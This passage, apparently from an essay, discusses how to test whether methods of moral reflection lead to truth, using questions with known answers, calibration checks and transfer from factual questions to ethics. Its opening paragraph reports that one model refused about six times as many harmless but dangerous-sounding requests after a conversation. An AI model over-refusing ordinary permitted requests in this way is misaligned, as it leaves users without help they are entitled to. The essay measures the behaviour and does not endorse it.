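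A model that refuses every request gives a constant verdict, and it will never help anyone do harm. To check for this, the researchers in the same experiment also gave the models harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). For most of the models tested, the gain in safety after a conversation didn't come just from refusing more often. Grok 4.3, however, refused about six times as many harmless requests after the conversation as before it.

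### Questions with known answers

These controls can reveal particular faults, but they don't show how often a way of reflecting leads to the truth. A researcher can measure that by testing the method on questions with known answers. Participants would spend the same amount of time with the same advisers, but discuss a historical dispute, a medical question or a puzzle about probability.

The researcher could then find out whether passing the three tests predicts being right. Suppose she tries 200 such questions. All the runs agree on 120, and they are right on 108 of those, or 90%. The runs disagree on the other 80, and the majority is right on 48 of those, or 60%. Agreement would then help her predict which answers are right, at least for these questions. It would not help if the majority were right 75% of the time in both groups. She could use her results to replace some of the invented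 numbers in the calculation about shared bias with measured ones.

The researcher should include questions that most people get wrong in the same way, because these reveal shared biases. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens a different door with nothing behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Most people think switching makes no difference, but it raises the chance of winning from one in three to two in three. If people with different advisers all finish their discussions sure that it makes no difference, their agreement is not a sign of truth. A language model's training data will contain this puzzle many times, so the researcher would need to write new puzzles for the model.

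She can also ask reflectors how sure they are. They are well calibrated if they are right about 90% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. A month of discussion could make them more confident without making them more accurate, and she couldn't detect this from agreement between runs or from stable verdicts.

Moral questions would be better still, but when a moral question has an agreed answer, that answer is usually common knowledge, so a reflector can pass by repeating what it has heard. One way around this is to train a language model only on text from before 1700, when few writers condemned slavery outright, and see whether reflection leads it to do so. This treats the wrongness of slavery as known, which most people would accept. However, there may not be enough text from that period to train a capable model, and one success would not show that the method works on questions that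 are still open.

### Whether the results carry over to ethics

Even a method that did very well on factual questions might be the wrong one for ethics. Scientists often prefer simple theories, and if that preference has served them well, it is because the truth in their field is often simple. It doesn't follow that the best moral theory is simple. The problem is worse on an anti-realist view, because there is no independent moral truth for a method to be accurate about. So it is unclear why Anna should use rules that worked in physics to weigh a pig's suffering against her dinner.

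This is a good objection to taking a complete method from one subject and using it in another. If a reflector has learned from physics to give up any intuition that complicates a theory, its success in physics is no reason to trust its judgments about pigs. The preference for systematic theories in the simulations of reflective equilibrium carries the same risk.

The best reply is to use questions with known answers to find faults in a method, not to certify it as good at ethics. Moral reflection includes many steps that aren't specifically moral. Anna has to work out whether pigs feel pain, whether a conclusion follows and whether two of her beliefs conflict. If she reliably accepts invalid arguments about probability from a friendly adviser, she will probably accept invalid arguments about meat too. A subjectivist can accept this reply as long as Anna doesn't want her values to depend on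 such mistakes, because she can then object to them by her own standards without supposing that there is an independent truth about meat.

The reply works only for abilities that the two subjects share. Someone can be excellent at probability and indifferent to cruelty. A researcher can reduce this problem by choosing questions closer to ethics that still have answers she can check. She might ask participants to predict whether a remark will hurt a friend, which of two pens a pig will choose, or whether patients will regret an operation. These questions draw on sympathy and imagination as well as logic. If a month with an adviser made people worse at answering them, Anna would have a reason to distrust that adviser about meat, whatever she thinks makes a moral verdict correct.
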